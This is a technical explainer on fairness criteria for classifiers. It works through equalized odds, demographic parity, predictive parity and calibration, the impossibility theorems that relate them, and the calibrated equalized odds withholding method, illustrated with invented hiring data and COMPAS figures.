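Under equalized odds, the ratio of selection rates for a classifier better than chance lies between the ratio of the base rates (here 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4) and 1. If the ratio of base rates is at least four-fifths, the ratio of selection rates will be too. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, an equalized odds classifier passes only if its TPR is at most twice its FPR, which makes it a poor classifier. One with a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.3 just passes, while a perfect classifier has a ratio of 0.4 and fails.

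When base rates are closer, or the original error rates widened the gap in selection rates, the ratio between those rates can improve enough to pass the 0.8 test. Narla applied Fairlearn's equalized odds tool to an income model built on US census data and compared each racial group's selection rate with that of white respondents. Five groups started below 0.8, and four of them rose above it. The ratio rose from 0.72 to 0.83 for Black respondents and from 0.70 to 0.92 for multiracial respondents. Some of the improvement may have come from the tool optimizing for balanced accuracy instead of using the model's default threshold.

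A ratio near 1 can also hide a large change in how many people the classifier flags. Narla found that a model of defaults on Lending Club loans flagged borrowers in the lowest income quartile 2.78 times as often as those in the highest. A fairness constraint brought the ratio to 0.97 by raising the predicted default rate from under 4 percent to about 40 percent in every quartile, twice the actual rate.

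### The compatibility theorems of 2026

Two papers from 2026 examine how far demographic parity (also called statistical parity) and equalized odds can be satisfied at the same time. The basic conflict between them was already known and appears in the textbook by Barocas and colleagues. The newer papers examine its consequences for audits and for classifiers that satisfy each criterion only approximately.

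*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) proves two theorems about this conflict. The first uses the same subtraction as above to show that if error rates are equal, equal selection rates require equal base rates or a TPR equal to the FPR. The second starts with equal selection rates. If a group's selection rate is fixed at q, its possible combinations of FPR and TPR form a straight line with slope 1 − 1/μ, where μ is the group's base rate. Groups with different base rates therefore have lines with different slopes, which cross only where the FPR and the TPR both equal q, meaning that the classifier selects at random.

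In their invented mortgage example, a third of 6,000 experienced workers and a tenth of 2,000 young workers repay on time. With a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.3 in both groups, the bank selects 43 percent of the experienced workers and 34 percent of the young ones. To select 30 percent of each group while keeping both TPRs at 0.7, it needs an FPR of 0.10 for experienced workers and about 0.26 for young ones. Selecting 30 percent of each group at random would equalize the selection rates, TPRs and FPRs, but it would defeat the purpose of having a classifier.

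Bargh and colleagues, at the research centre of the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, are concerned that auditors often check only selection rates because they have no record of true outcomes. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends such a check for risk profiling. The check can miss unequal error rates, and it may also flag a system whose error rates are equal. Bargh and colleagues recommend investigating whether base rates differ before drawing a conclusion from equal or unequal selection rates.

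Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, extend the result from single decisions to whole scores. If a score has the same distribution in both groups overall, and also among people with the same outcome, then differing base rates force it to be independent of the outcome. No choice of threshold can make such a score useful. They also proved an approximate version. For yes-or-no decisions, it says that in each group:

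|TPR − FPR| ≤ (demographic parity gap + equalized odds gap) / |difference in base rates|

Suppose two groups have base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, and an employer wants TPR minus FPR to be 0.5. The equalized odds gap and the demographic parity gap must then add up to at least 0.15, so an equalized odds gap of 0.05 would leave a demographic parity gap of at least 0.10. For the same performance, this minimum total is lower when the base rates are closer. In the versions of the datasets that Zhao and colleagues used, base rates differed by 0.196 between men and women in Adult and by 0.129 between black and white defendants in COMPAS, so the gaps would have to total at least 0.098 and 0.065, respectively.

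Classifiers that satisfy equalized odds exactly lie on this limit. The employer can shrink the demographic parity gap by giving the same fixed answer to a random share of applicants in both groups, but this shrinks TPR minus FPR in the same proportion. If the employer in the first hiring example automatically rejected a random half of all applicants, the gap would fall from 0.14 to 0.07, and TPR minus FPR from 0.47 to 0.23.

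Post-processing has more options when it can use scores instead of only predicted labels. Smola and Smola computed the best equalized odds rules on Adult, COMPAS and California income data, using ten random splits of each. In all 30 cases, the highest TPR minus FPR under equalized odds matched the highest that any threshold could achieve in the group that was harder to predict, so equalized odds did not make that group worse off on this measure.

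### Is the remaining gap legitimate?

Hardt and colleagues accept the remaining gap in selection rates. Even a perfect predictor produces a gap when base rates differ, and in their view such a predictor "can hardly be considered discriminatory", because it matches what actually happened. Equalized odds lets decisions differ between groups only to the extent that outcomes do. On this reasoning, the second hiring classifier was unfair despite its equal selection rates, because qualified applicants had a 50 percent chance of an offer if they were from A and a 70 percent chance if they were from B.

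Forcing the gap in selection rates to zero also guarantees errors. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that no classifier satisfying demographic parity can have low error in both groups when base rates differ. An employer who selects 30 percent of a group in which 50 percent are qualified must wrongly reject at least 20 percent of the group. More generally, a group's error rate is at least the difference between its selection rate and its base rate. If selection rates are equal, the two groups' error rates must therefore add up to at least the difference in base rates. In the hiring examples that difference is 30 percentage points, so at least one group has an error rate of 15 percent or more, however good the data.

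This defence of the gap depends on accurate base rates, but the recorded outcomes behind them may be wrong. Suppose half of B would do the job well, as in A, but supervisors unfairly give bad ratings to three-fifths of B's good workers. The recorded base rate in B is then 0.2. A classifier that reproduced the ratings perfectly would satisfy equalized odds when measured against those ratings, and would select 50 percent of A and 20 percent of B. The whole gap of 0.30 would come from the supervisors' unfair ratings, and the TPR for workers in B who are actually good would be 0.4. Bargh and colleagues consider recorded outcomes more trustworthy for loans, where a borrower either repaid on time or did not, than for past human judgments such as hiring decisions. Hardt and colleagues warn that the measured outcome may be unreliable or biased, and that satisfying equalized odds does not prove a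 system fair.

Accurate outcome data can also reflect past injustice. If one group has less wealth because earlier generations faced discrimination, its members may really default more often, and a lender that predicts this correctly will pass the disadvantage on. Adjusting error rates doesn't address that. Bargh and colleagues suggest tackling the causes of unequal base rates in society, which would also remove the conflict between the fairness criteria. A lender can't do that by changing a threshold. Someone who considers the difference in base rates unjust has a reason to care about selection rates directly.

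### Differences in overall error rates

Equal TPRs and FPRs do not give the groups equal accuracy either. In the same terms as the selection rate, a group's error rate is:

error rate = μ × (1 − TPR) + (1 − μ) × FPR = FPR + μ × (1 − TPR − FPR)

Subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives, under equalized odds:

difference in error rates = |1 − TPR − FPR| × |difference in base rates|

In the first hiring example this is 0.219 × 0.3, or about 0.066, up from 0.04 before post-processing. The difference also grows with the second classifier, from 0.08 to about 0.096. As with selection rates, the difference grows whenever it started out smaller than the product.

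This conflict is easier to avoid than the one with demographic parity. Zhao and colleagues, who derived the identity, point out that the difference disappears whenever the false positive and false negative rates are equal, which an informative classifier can achieve. The first hiring classifier can do so at a shared TPR of 9/13 and FPR of 4/13. Both groups then have an error rate of about 31 percent, compared with 23 percent overall at the point with the fewest mistakes.

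Zhao and colleagues found the same trade-off with methods that adjust the model during training. On Adult, two methods with a small equalized odds gap still had overall error rates that differed by about 0.12 between groups. A third method also gave the two kinds of mistake equal weight, and at its strongest setting it nearly eliminated this difference. Its combined error was higher because only a quarter of the people in the data have high incomes, and equal weighting produces many more false positives.

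## What equal error rates do to predictive values and calibration

In the first hiring example, post-processing lowered the share of people selected from group B who were qualified from 60 percent to 50 percent. The share for group A stayed at 80 percent, so the PPV gap rose from 0.20 to 0.30. With the second classifier, post-processing reduced the gap from about 0.37 to 0.31. When base rates differ, equal error rates always leave a PPV gap unless the classifier makes no false positives, but the gap can be larger or smaller than the original.

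### The odds that a "yes" is correct

The qualified people who receive a "yes" make up μ × TPR of a group, and the unqualified people who receive one make up (1 − μ) × FPR. Dividing the first share by the second gives the odds that a "yes" is correct:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = (TPR / FPR) × μ / (1 − μ)

Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a PPV of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4. The ratio TPR / FPR measures how strongly a "yes" is evidence that someone is qualified. The last factor is the base-rate odds, which are 1 in A and 0.25 in B. Equalized odds gives both groups the same TPR / FPR, so the odds that a "yes" is correct are four times as high in A as in B, whichever shared point the developer picks.

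| | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier: TPR / FPR | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| First classifier: PPV | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| First classifier: negative predictive value | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Second classifier: TPR / FPR | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Second classifier: PPV | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Second classifier: negative predictive value | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

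With the first classifier, a "yes" was stronger evidence in B than in A, which partly offset B's lower base rate. Post-processing removed that advantage, so the gap in positive predictive value widened. With the second classifier, a "yes" was stronger evidence in A, so equalizing the ratio of true to false positive rates narrowed the gap. The gap in selection rates moved in the opposite direction in both examples, but both gaps can shrink together.

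Neither group's PPV rose in either example, and flipping yes-or-no labels can never raise it if the classifier is better than chance. Giving a "yes" to people the classifier rejected lowers the PPV, and taking a "yes" away from accepted people at random leaves it unchanged. A developer who has scores can usually raise a group's PPV by raising its threshold.

ProPublica's COMPAS counts show the same effect on real data. With equal weight on both kinds of mistake, the linear program gives both groups an FPR of about 38 percent and a TPR of about 62 percent. To get there, the rule turns 15 percent of black defendants' high-risk ratings into low ones and 19 percent of white defendants' low-risk ratings into high ones. The PPV stays at 63 percent for black defendants and falls from 59 to 51 percent for white defendants, so a gap of 4 percentage points becomes one of 12. (The processing error that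 Barenstein traced makes all of these predictive values too high.)

### Chouldechova's theorem

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, wrote the same identity the other way round:

FPR = μ / (1 − μ) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ. This explains the COMPAS dispute. In the COMPAS data, 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended, so at any cutoff where the two groups had the same PPV, their false positive and false negative rates could not both be equal.

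The identity allows two exceptions. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, and it also disappears if the classifier makes no false positives, because the PPV is then 1 in both groups. Such a classifier can still miss many qualified people. Summaries of the theorem usually give the second exception as perfect prediction, which is correct if the negative predictive values must match too. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) stresses that the theorem establishes only when the criteria cannot hold together. Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy both, but a classifier can still fail either one.

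Chouldechova listed three ways to give up one of the equalities. A developer can keep PPVs and false positive rates equal and let false negative rates differ, but on the COMPAS data this would raise the false negative rate for black defendants from 28 to about 70 percent. Keeping PPVs and false negative rates equal makes false positive rates differ instead, which shifts the disparity to people who do not reoffend. The third option is to keep both error rates equal and let PPVs differ. She thought this might be preferable in at least some cases, and noted that separate cutoffs for each group could achieve it.

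Her reason was that two groups with equal PPVs can still receive very different punishment. If a high-risk rating adds a fixed amount to a sentence, the average sentences of non-reoffenders in the two groups differ by that amount times the difference in the groups' FPRs. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for black as for white defendants. After she adjusted for age, sex, prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.72 times as high.

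### The theorem for scores

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for probability scores. Its fairness conditions are calibration within groups and equal generalized error rates, which are based on average scores.

Their proof needs only averages. Let x be the average score of people with a negative outcome and y the average score of people with a positive one. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate:

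(1 − μ)x + μy = μ

This rearranges to (1 − μ)x = μ(1 − y). The generalized false positive rate is x and the generalized false negative rate is 1 − y, so calibration fixes the ratio of the first to the second at μ / (1 − μ). Groups with different base rates have different ratios, so both error rates can match across groups only if they are zero, meaning prediction is perfect. In the hiring example, suppose unqualified people average a score of 0.1 in both groups. Calibration then requires qualified people to average a score of 0.9 in A and 0.6 in B. Pleiss and colleagues drew this proof as a picture, which the next section uses.

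The result holds for any method of computing scores, so it applies to human judges who estimate probabilities as well as to software. Smola and Smola showed that changing the scale does not avoid the result either. Suppose each score, such as a 7, stands for the same risk in both groups, whatever that risk is. If base rates differ and people with the same outcome have the same distribution of scores in both groups, the scores must still predict outcomes perfectly.

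When base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as their score satisfies all the conditions, but it doesn't tell people apart. A more informative solution may not exist. If people with identical files must receive the same score, deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

Both theorems treat base rates as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* models people as responding to the consequences of a decision, and their responses can bring the base rates together.

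### How much a tolerance helps

Few organizations need exact equality, so the theorems' practical importance depends on whether similar limits apply when small gaps are acceptable. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version for this case. If the fairness conditions hold to within 1 percent, their bound implies that either the base rates differ by at most about 10.5 percentage points or people with a positive outcome have an average score of at least 0.895.

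The general bound is loose, and a direct calculation for the hiring example gives a stricter limit. If the scores are exactly calibrated and each generalized error rate differs by at most 0.05 between the groups, qualified people must have an average score of at least 0.92 in A and 0.87 in B, which few hiring models achieve.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic in *The Possibility of Fairness*. They argue that practitioners often accept differences of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points, and that many combinations of error rates satisfy all the criteria within those tolerances, even when base rates differ moderately. They found such models in experiments on five real datasets, and found more of them when the decision maker could select only a few people. Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022) based a post-processing method on the same idea in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*.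 A later section covers such methods.

The odds formula shows that both sides are partly right. Suppose two groups have equal error rates and their PPVs may differ by at most 0.05. If their base rates are 0.5 and 0.4, the TPR must be at least 7.3 times the FPR (for example, 0.80 against 0.11), which a good classifier can achieve. If their base rates are 0.5 and 0.2, the TPR must be at least about 55 times the FPR (0.80 against 0.015), which very few classifiers could achieve.

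A large set of arithmetically possible error rates also may not include the ones a developer wants. Chouldechova plotted the error rates arithmetically possible for black defendants if their PPV could differ slightly from the white defendants' 0.591, and found a "quite large" region even for small differences. But giving black defendants the same error rates as white defendants would require a PPV of about 0.70, which is outside the regions she drew for differences of 0.05 and 0.10 and inside only the region for 0.125. Matching the error rates would also require a more informative score for black defendants than COMPAS provided.

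### Changing decisions and changing scores

Separate thresholds for each group leave everyone's score unchanged. If a score of 0.6 meant a 60 percent chance in both groups before post-processing, it still does afterward. The thresholds change who receives a "yes", and therefore the share of "yes" decisions that are correct (the PPV). Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2018) proved in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* that when decisions are based on calibrated scores, the PPV is the average score of the people who receive a "yes".

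The first hiring classifier gives only labels, but the employer can turn them into calibrated scores. In B, 60 percent of the accepted applicants and 10 percent of the rejected ones are qualified, so their scores are 0.6 and 0.1. After post-processing, 250 members of B have a "yes", of whom 200 score 0.6 and 50 score 0.1. Their average score, 0.5, is the new PPV. A manager needs the individual scores to tell the 200 from the 50, because all 250 have the same label.

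A developer might instead replace the score with one that satisfies equalized odds, so that any single threshold produces equal error rates. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, the new score cannot be calibrated in both groups. Hardt and colleagues constructed an example in which the base rates are 88 percent and 12 percent. A given value of the best unconstrained score means the same thing in both groups. Subtracting a constant from that score in one group and adding the same constant in the other produces the best score that satisfies equalized odds. A value of 0 on the new score means an 88 percent chance of the positive outcome in the first group and a 12 percent chance in the second.

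Recalibrating the new scores separately in each group would restore calibration but undo the equality of error rates. In the hiring example, the post-processed "yes" and "no" would become scores of 0.8 and 0.31 in A, and 0.5 and 0.1 in B. The average score of qualified people would then be 0.62 in A and 0.35 in B.

An organization that needs both calibrated scores and decisions with equal error rates can therefore store the original scores and apply the group thresholds only when it makes decisions. The scores stay calibrated, but the theorems still apply to the decisions, so their predictive values will differ between groups. This works only if the people who act on the decisions do not reinterpret them.

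### Why users read the same output differently

Kleinberg and colleagues use the example of a disease that is more common in women than in men. Suppose 20 percent of women and 5 percent of men are carriers, and a test has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 for both sexes. Of 1,000 women, 180 carriers and 80 healthy women test positive, so a woman who tests positive has a 69 percent chance of being a carrier. Of 1,000 men, 45 carriers and 95 healthy men test positive, so a man who tests positive has a 32 percent chance.

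A doctor who treats anyone with more than a 50 percent chance of being a carrier would treat the women who test positive but not the men. The test satisfies equalized odds, but the treatment decisions do not, since 90 percent of female carriers are treated and no male carriers are. The doctor has not misused the test, because treating everyone who tests positive, regardless of sex, would break the 50 percent rule by including men who are probably healthy.

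When error rates are equal across two racial groups but base rates differ, a high-risk label means a higher chance of reoffending in the group with the higher base rate. A judge who sees only the label and cares about that chance therefore has a reason to consider the defendant's race. If the law forbids this, the judge must interpret the label the same way for both groups, which will overstate the risk in one and understate it in the other.

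*Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making* (2017) formalizes the problem with a condition called rational fairness, which roughly requires that a rational person using the output has no reason to treat the groups differently. When error rates are approximately equal, this condition amounts to approximate predictive parity. Under equalized odds, a rational user therefore still has a reason to consider group membership unless base rates are close or prediction is nearly perfect.

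### Equalizing predictive values instead

Canetti and colleagues asked whether a developer who starts with calibrated scores could equalize the predictive values directly. No method can do this for every set of calibrated scores. For example, if a model gives everyone their group's base rate as a score, the scores are calibrated, but any decision based on them has a PPV equal to the base rate in each group. If the base rates differ, no choice of who gets a "yes" can make the PPVs match.

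Equalizing predictive values is easier when both groups have the same range of scores. A single threshold may still not equalize the PPV unless only people with the highest possible score get a "yes". But a developer who uses a separate threshold for each group, and decides at random for people exactly on it, can set both PPVs to the same value, anywhere between the higher base rate and the highest score. The same approach works for the negative predictive value, but thresholds cannot always equalize the PPV and the negative predictive value at once.

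Equal PPVs can also require a stricter standard for the disadvantaged group. In one example from Canetti and colleagues, most people in the group with the lower base rate have low scores, and most people in the other group have high ones. At a shared threshold, the other group has the higher PPV. Bringing both PPVs to 0.77 requires a higher threshold for the group with the lower base rate, so some of its members are refused with scores that would be accepted in the other group, an outcome the researchers call "blatantly unfair".

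They then let the classifier defer, or pass a case to another decision maker, such as a human panel or a more expensive test. With two thresholds per group, the classifier outputs "yes" above the higher one, "no" below the lower one, and defers in between. If the groups have the same range of scores, the developer can always choose thresholds that equalize both predictive values among the cases not deferred. On the COMPAS scores of 5,278 black and white defendants, this method approximately equalized both values while deferring fewer than 20 percent of cases.

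A different deferral rule can equalize the PPV, the negative predictive value, the TPR and the FPR among the cases that the classifier decides. The classifier defers at random, with probabilities that depend on score and group and are chosen so that the remaining people have the same distribution of scores in each group. It then applies one threshold to everyone who remains. This does not contradict the theorems, because calibrated scores with equal distributions imply equal base rates among the remaining people. On the COMPAS data, the rule required deferring about 25 percent of all cases if only white defendants could be deferred, about 36 percent if only black defendants could be, and about 25 percent if the same share of each group was deferred.

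This method mostly defers on defendants with very high or very low scores, about whom the classifier is relatively confident, because the two groups' score distributions differ most at the extremes. Canetti and colleagues suggest that a second look at these cases might reveal systemic bias, since a score that is much more common in one group deserves scrutiny.

The reported error rates also exclude deferred cases. If a classifier gives a "yes" to half of the people with a negative outcome, its FPR among decided cases is 0.5 when it gives the other half a "no", but 1 when it defers on all of them. Deferral helps most when the second decision maker is nearly always right and the delay does little harm. If the second process is an invasive medical test or a less accurate panel, the people sent to it may be worse off. Canetti and colleagues conclude that deferral transforms unfairness rather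 than fixing it. Deferral does not change the full groups' base rates, so the two stages together still cannot equalize all four measures unless their combined decisions are perfect.

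## How the calibrated variant works

Calibrated scores cannot fully satisfy equalized odds when groups have different base rates and prediction is imperfect. Pleiss and colleagues found that such scores can satisfy only one condition on the error rates. Their method meets that condition by replacing randomly chosen people's scores with their group's base rate.

### Error rates for scores

The method uses two generalized error rates, which are the mean score of people with a negative outcome and one minus the mean score of people with a positive outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues had earlier compared the same mean scores across groups. They used the term "balance for the negative class" when the groups' means were equal among people with a negative outcome, and "balance for the positive class" when they were equal among people with a positive outcome.

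Suppose a recruitment service estimates each candidate's chance of being a high earner, and recruiters use the score to decide what salary to offer. A false negative is then a high earner whom the score underrates. These invented figures describe 2,100 men and 2,100 women:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People who score 0.8 | 700 (560 high earners) | 300 (240 high earners) |
| People with the lower score | 1,400 at 0.2 (280 high earners) | 1,800 at 0.1 (180 high earners) |
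| Base rate | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Generalized false negative rate | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Generalized false positive rate | 0.267 | 0.125 |

The scores are calibrated in both groups, since each score equals the share of high earners among the people who receive it. For example, 80 percent of the people who score 0.8 are high earners. Among high-earning men, 560 score 0.8 and 280 score 0.2. Their mean score is 0.6, which gives a generalized false negative rate of 0.4. High-earning women have a mean score of only 0.5, which gives a rate of 0.5.

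### One line for each group

As in the proof by Kleinberg and colleagues, calibration fixes the ratio between a group's two generalized error rates:

false negative rate = (1 − μ) / μ × false positive rate

If we plot the generalized false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the generalized false negative rate on the vertical, all the calibrated scores for one group therefore lie on a straight line through the origin. The line's slope is 1.5 for the men and 4 for the women. Low values are good on both axes, unlike on the earlier graph of FPR and TPR.

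Prediction is perfect at the origin. At the other end of the line, everyone in the group receives the base rate as a score, so the false positive rate is μ and the false negative rate is 1 − μ. Pleiss and colleagues proved that no calibrated score can do worse than this. Between the two ends, a score's position depends on how widely the scores spread. Their formulas for the two rates can be rearranged as:

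false positive rate = μ × (1 − q)

false negative rate = (1 − μ) × (1 − q)

Here q is the variance of the scores divided by μ(1 − μ), the variance of the outcome. It is 0 if everyone's score is the base rate and 1 if prediction is perfect. In the example, q is 1/3 for men and 3/8 for women.

Moving a decision threshold trades false positives against false negatives. Within a group, calibrated scores don't allow this trade-off between the generalized false-positive and false-negative rates, because the two rise and fall together. A developer can lower them only by making the scores more informative.

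Equalized odds for scores requires both groups to be at the same point on the graph, but lines with different slopes cross only at the origin.

### A single equal-cost constraint

Pleiss and colleagues therefore replaced the two conditions of equalized odds with one. They defined a group's cost as:

cost = a × false positive rate + b × false negative rate

The weights a and b cannot be negative or both zero, and they may differ between groups. The new condition requires scores to be calibrated in both groups and costs to be equal between them. Setting a to 0 and b to 1 in both groups equalizes the generalized false negative rates, which places the groups at the same height on the graph. Setting a to 1 and b to 0 in both groups equalizes the generalized false positive rates.

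A weighted sum suits cases where both mistakes hurt the person. For a model that predicts heart conditions, Pleiss and colleagues counted a missed condition three times as heavily as a false alarm. They averaged these weighted errors over everyone in the group, which multiplies the false positive rate by 1 − μ and the false negative rate by μ. For calibrated scores, the two products are equal, so if calibration is exact, any other weights would give the same solution as 3 to 1. The constraint then requires both groups to have the same mean squared error, the average squared distance between score and outcome.

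The choice among the three kinds of constraint matters much more, because it determines which group counts as better served. In the example, men have the lower false negative rate, while women have the lower false positive rate and the lower mean squared error (0.10, compared with 0.16 for men).

### The withholding algorithm

The developer starts with calibrated scores that can't be improved using the available data and features. If a model's outputs are not calibrated, the developer must correct them first, for example with Platt scaling, which passes them through a fitted S-shaped curve. Recalibrating at the end would change the scores again and make the groups' costs unequal. Adding the equal-cost constraint during training is also difficult, because even logistic regression, which normally produces well-calibrated scores, can lose calibration under such constraints.

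Next, the developer measures both groups' costs on a separate sample with known outcomes. The group with the higher cost keeps its scores because no better ones are available, so the costs can match only if the other group's cost rises. For each member of the lower-cost group, the algorithm has probability α of replacing the score with that group's base rate and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

The formula for α needs three costs: the higher group's cost, the lower group's cost, and the cost the lower group would have if everyone in it received the base rate (the base-rate cost). The random choice ignores outcomes, so on average it replaces the scores of the same share, α, of high earners and of everyone else. Generalized error rates are averages of scores, so the lower group's new cost is:

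new cost = (1 − α) × lower cost + α × base-rate cost

Setting this equal to the higher cost gives:

α = (higher cost − lower cost) / (base-rate cost − lower cost)

Suppose the recruitment service wants equal generalized false negative rates. The rate is 0.5 for women and 0.4 for men, and it would be 0.6 for men if every man's score were the men's base rate. So α = (0.5 − 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.5, and the algorithm withholds half of the men's predictions. In expectation, 350 men who scored 0.8 and 700 who scored 0.2 now score 0.4. Of the 840 high-earning men, 280 now score 0.8, 140 score 0.2 and 420 score 0.4. Their mean score is 0.5, the same as for high-earning women.

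The group that loses predictions can be the one the model predicts less well. Men's scores explained a smaller share of the variation in outcomes than women's (1/3 against 3/8), and withholding half of the men's scores cuts their share to 1/6. Men had the lower false negative rate only because their higher base rate raises their scores overall.

### Why calibration survives

The men who keep a score of 0.8 are a random sample of all the men who had it, so about 80 percent of them are high earners. Likewise, about 20 percent of the men who keep a score of 0.2 are high earners. The men whose predictions the algorithm withholds are a random sample of all men, so about 40 percent are high earners, which matches their new score of 0.4. If some men had originally scored 0.4, they would now share that score with the men whose predictions were withheld, but about 40 percent of each group would be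 high earners.

Withholding predictions also preserves approximate calibration. Pleiss and colleagues measured calibration error as the average gap between a score and the actual share of positive outcomes among people with that score. Withholding a share α of predictions multiplies this error by at most 1 − α, so withholding half at least halves it. Giving everyone the base rate would eliminate calibration error altogether, so a lower error here doesn't mean the predictions are better. The reduction also depends on knowing the base rate. If the share of high earners among men later fell to 30 percent, every replacement score of 0.4 would be too high.

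### When no solution exists

The probability α cannot exceed 1, so the method works only if the higher cost is no greater than the other group's base-rate cost. Otherwise, even withholding every prediction for that group would not raise its cost enough.

In the recruitment example, the same scores lead to different results depending on the constraint. Equalizing false negative rates means withholding half of the men's predictions. Equalizing false positive rates has no solution, because the men's rate is 0.267 and the women's would reach only 0.2 even if every woman received the women's base rate as her score. The formula gives an α of 1.89, but α cannot exceed 1. With the weighted cost from the heart model, α is exactly 1, so every woman would receive a score of 0.2 and the scores would no longer help identify which women are high earners.

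The larger the difference in base rates, the better the predictions must be. Equalizing false positive rates when base rates are 0.4 and 0.2 requires a q of at least 1 − 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 for the men. If the women's base rate were 0.3, a q of 0.25 would be enough, and the current scores would meet that requirement. In their own experiments, Pleiss and colleagues found it infeasible to equalize false positive rates on the COMPAS data.

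Software may not warn the user when α exceeds 1. In that case, an older release of AIF360 (2018) gives everyone in the lower-cost group the base rate and continues, because its code doesn't check the value of α. In the example, every woman would receive the base rate instead of her own prediction, and the false positive rates would still differ, at 0.267 and 0.2.

The default setting in that release, "weighted", also uses a different cost from the one in the heart experiment. It multiplies both error rates by 1 − μ, whereas the heart model's cost multiplies the false negative rate by μ. For calibrated scores, the default cost is always half the generalized false negative rate, so the setting has the same effect as the option for equalizing false negative rates. In the heart experiment, it would withhold half of the men's predictions instead of all of the women's.

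### The sense in which it is optimal

Each group's line contains exactly one point with a given cost, so fixing the higher-cost group's scores also fixes the other group's two generalized error rates. Pleiss and colleagues proved that no other pair of calibrated scores with equal costs has lower generalized error rates in either group.

The proof assumes that the developer cannot improve the original scores. It also covers only group averages, so it leaves open how the additional error should be distributed among individuals. Withholding scores is one of many ways to reach the same group error rates. The recruitment service could instead swap the scores of about 137 randomly chosen men who scored 0.8 with those of as many men who scored 0.2, then recalibrate. The higher score would fall to about 0.68 and the lower one would rise to about 0.26. Men's generalized error rates would be the same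 as under withholding, but every man would keep a score that carries some information.

### Why one constraint is the limit

When base rates differ, calibrated scores can equalize a second, distinct cost as well as the first only if prediction is perfect, as Pleiss and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues is the special case in which the two costs are the false positive rate and the false negative rate.

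The published proof relies on the number of equations. The two groups have four generalized error rates between them, and calibration and the two cost constraints give four independent linear equations, which can all hold only if all four rates are zero. The formulas with q give a shorter argument. Each group's cost is a fixed number times 1 − q, so equal costs require a specific ratio of the men's 1 − q to the women's. In the example, equal false negative rates require a ratio of 4/3, and equal false positive rates require 1/2. Both can hold only if 1 − q is zero for both groups. "Distinct" must therefore mean that the constraints require different ratios. The heart model's cost with weights of 1 and 3 and the same cost with equal weights are not distinct, because calibrated scores that satisfy one always satisfy the other.

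Pleiss and colleagues also proved an approximate version, which they did not intend as a tight bound. With base rates of 0.4 and 0.2, it multiplies the permitted gaps by 331,776, so it rules out nothing unless the gaps are below about three in a million. The direct calculation from the hiring example is more useful. By that calculation, the gaps can stay within 0.05 only if high earners have a mean score of at least 0.85 among men and 0.80 among women, well above their actual means.

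*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) gives a formula for the total inequality to be divided between the two error rates. When scores are calibrated within groups, a weighted sum of the two gaps in mean scores equals the overall mean squared error times a second factor, men's share of all high earners minus their share of everyone else. In the example, this total is 0.13 × 0.238, or about 0.031. Withholding raises the mean squared error to 0.15 and the total to about 0.036. It also reduces the false negative gap to zero, so the whole total comes from the false positive gap, the subject of the next section.

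### Objections to the method

Pleiss and colleagues called their findings unsettling and raised two objections to the algorithm. First, it equalizes costs only by making predictions strictly worse for one group. Second, no alternative can avoid this while keeping the scores calibrated and the costs equal, unless someone finds better scores for the other group. In the example, the women's scores do not change.

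The second objection is that the algorithm discards people's information at random. Of two men with identical files and scores of 0.8, one can keep his score while the other drops to 0.4. Of the 350 men who drop from 0.8 to 0.4, 280 are high earners, while the 700 men who rise from 0.2 to 0.4 benefit from the same random selection. Pleiss and colleagues expected most practitioners to object to this, especially in health care or criminal justice. A different algorithm might spread the burden more evenly, as the swap above does, but it could not reduce the group's total error.

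*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) makes both points more precise. The lottery ignores uncertainty, so it discards confident predictions as readily as doubtful ones. And if each group cares only about the accuracy of its own predictions, neither prefers the new scores, because women are indifferent and men are worse off. That argument is weaker when the groups compete for the same jobs, because a lower score for one candidate may then help another.

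Their alternative is to collect more information about the group that is harder to predict. On census income data and a Mexican household survey, this achieved calibration and equalized one error rate without randomization. With the same average amount of information per person, both groups had lower error rates than under withholding. The method requires that the decision maker can still collect more features, whereas Pleiss and colleagues assumed that no better scores were available. Pleiss and colleagues also concluded that improving predictions for the worse-served group would be the most meaningful change in the COMPAS case.

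### A misleading name

Pleiss and colleagues called their condition "Relaxed Equalized Odds with Calibration". The common name, "calibrated equalized odds", drops the word "relaxed", so it can give the impression that the method achieves both equalized odds and calibration. Theorem 1 shows that this is impossible when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. The method equalizes a single cost function across the groups, and if that function is one of the two error rates, the other error rate must differ.

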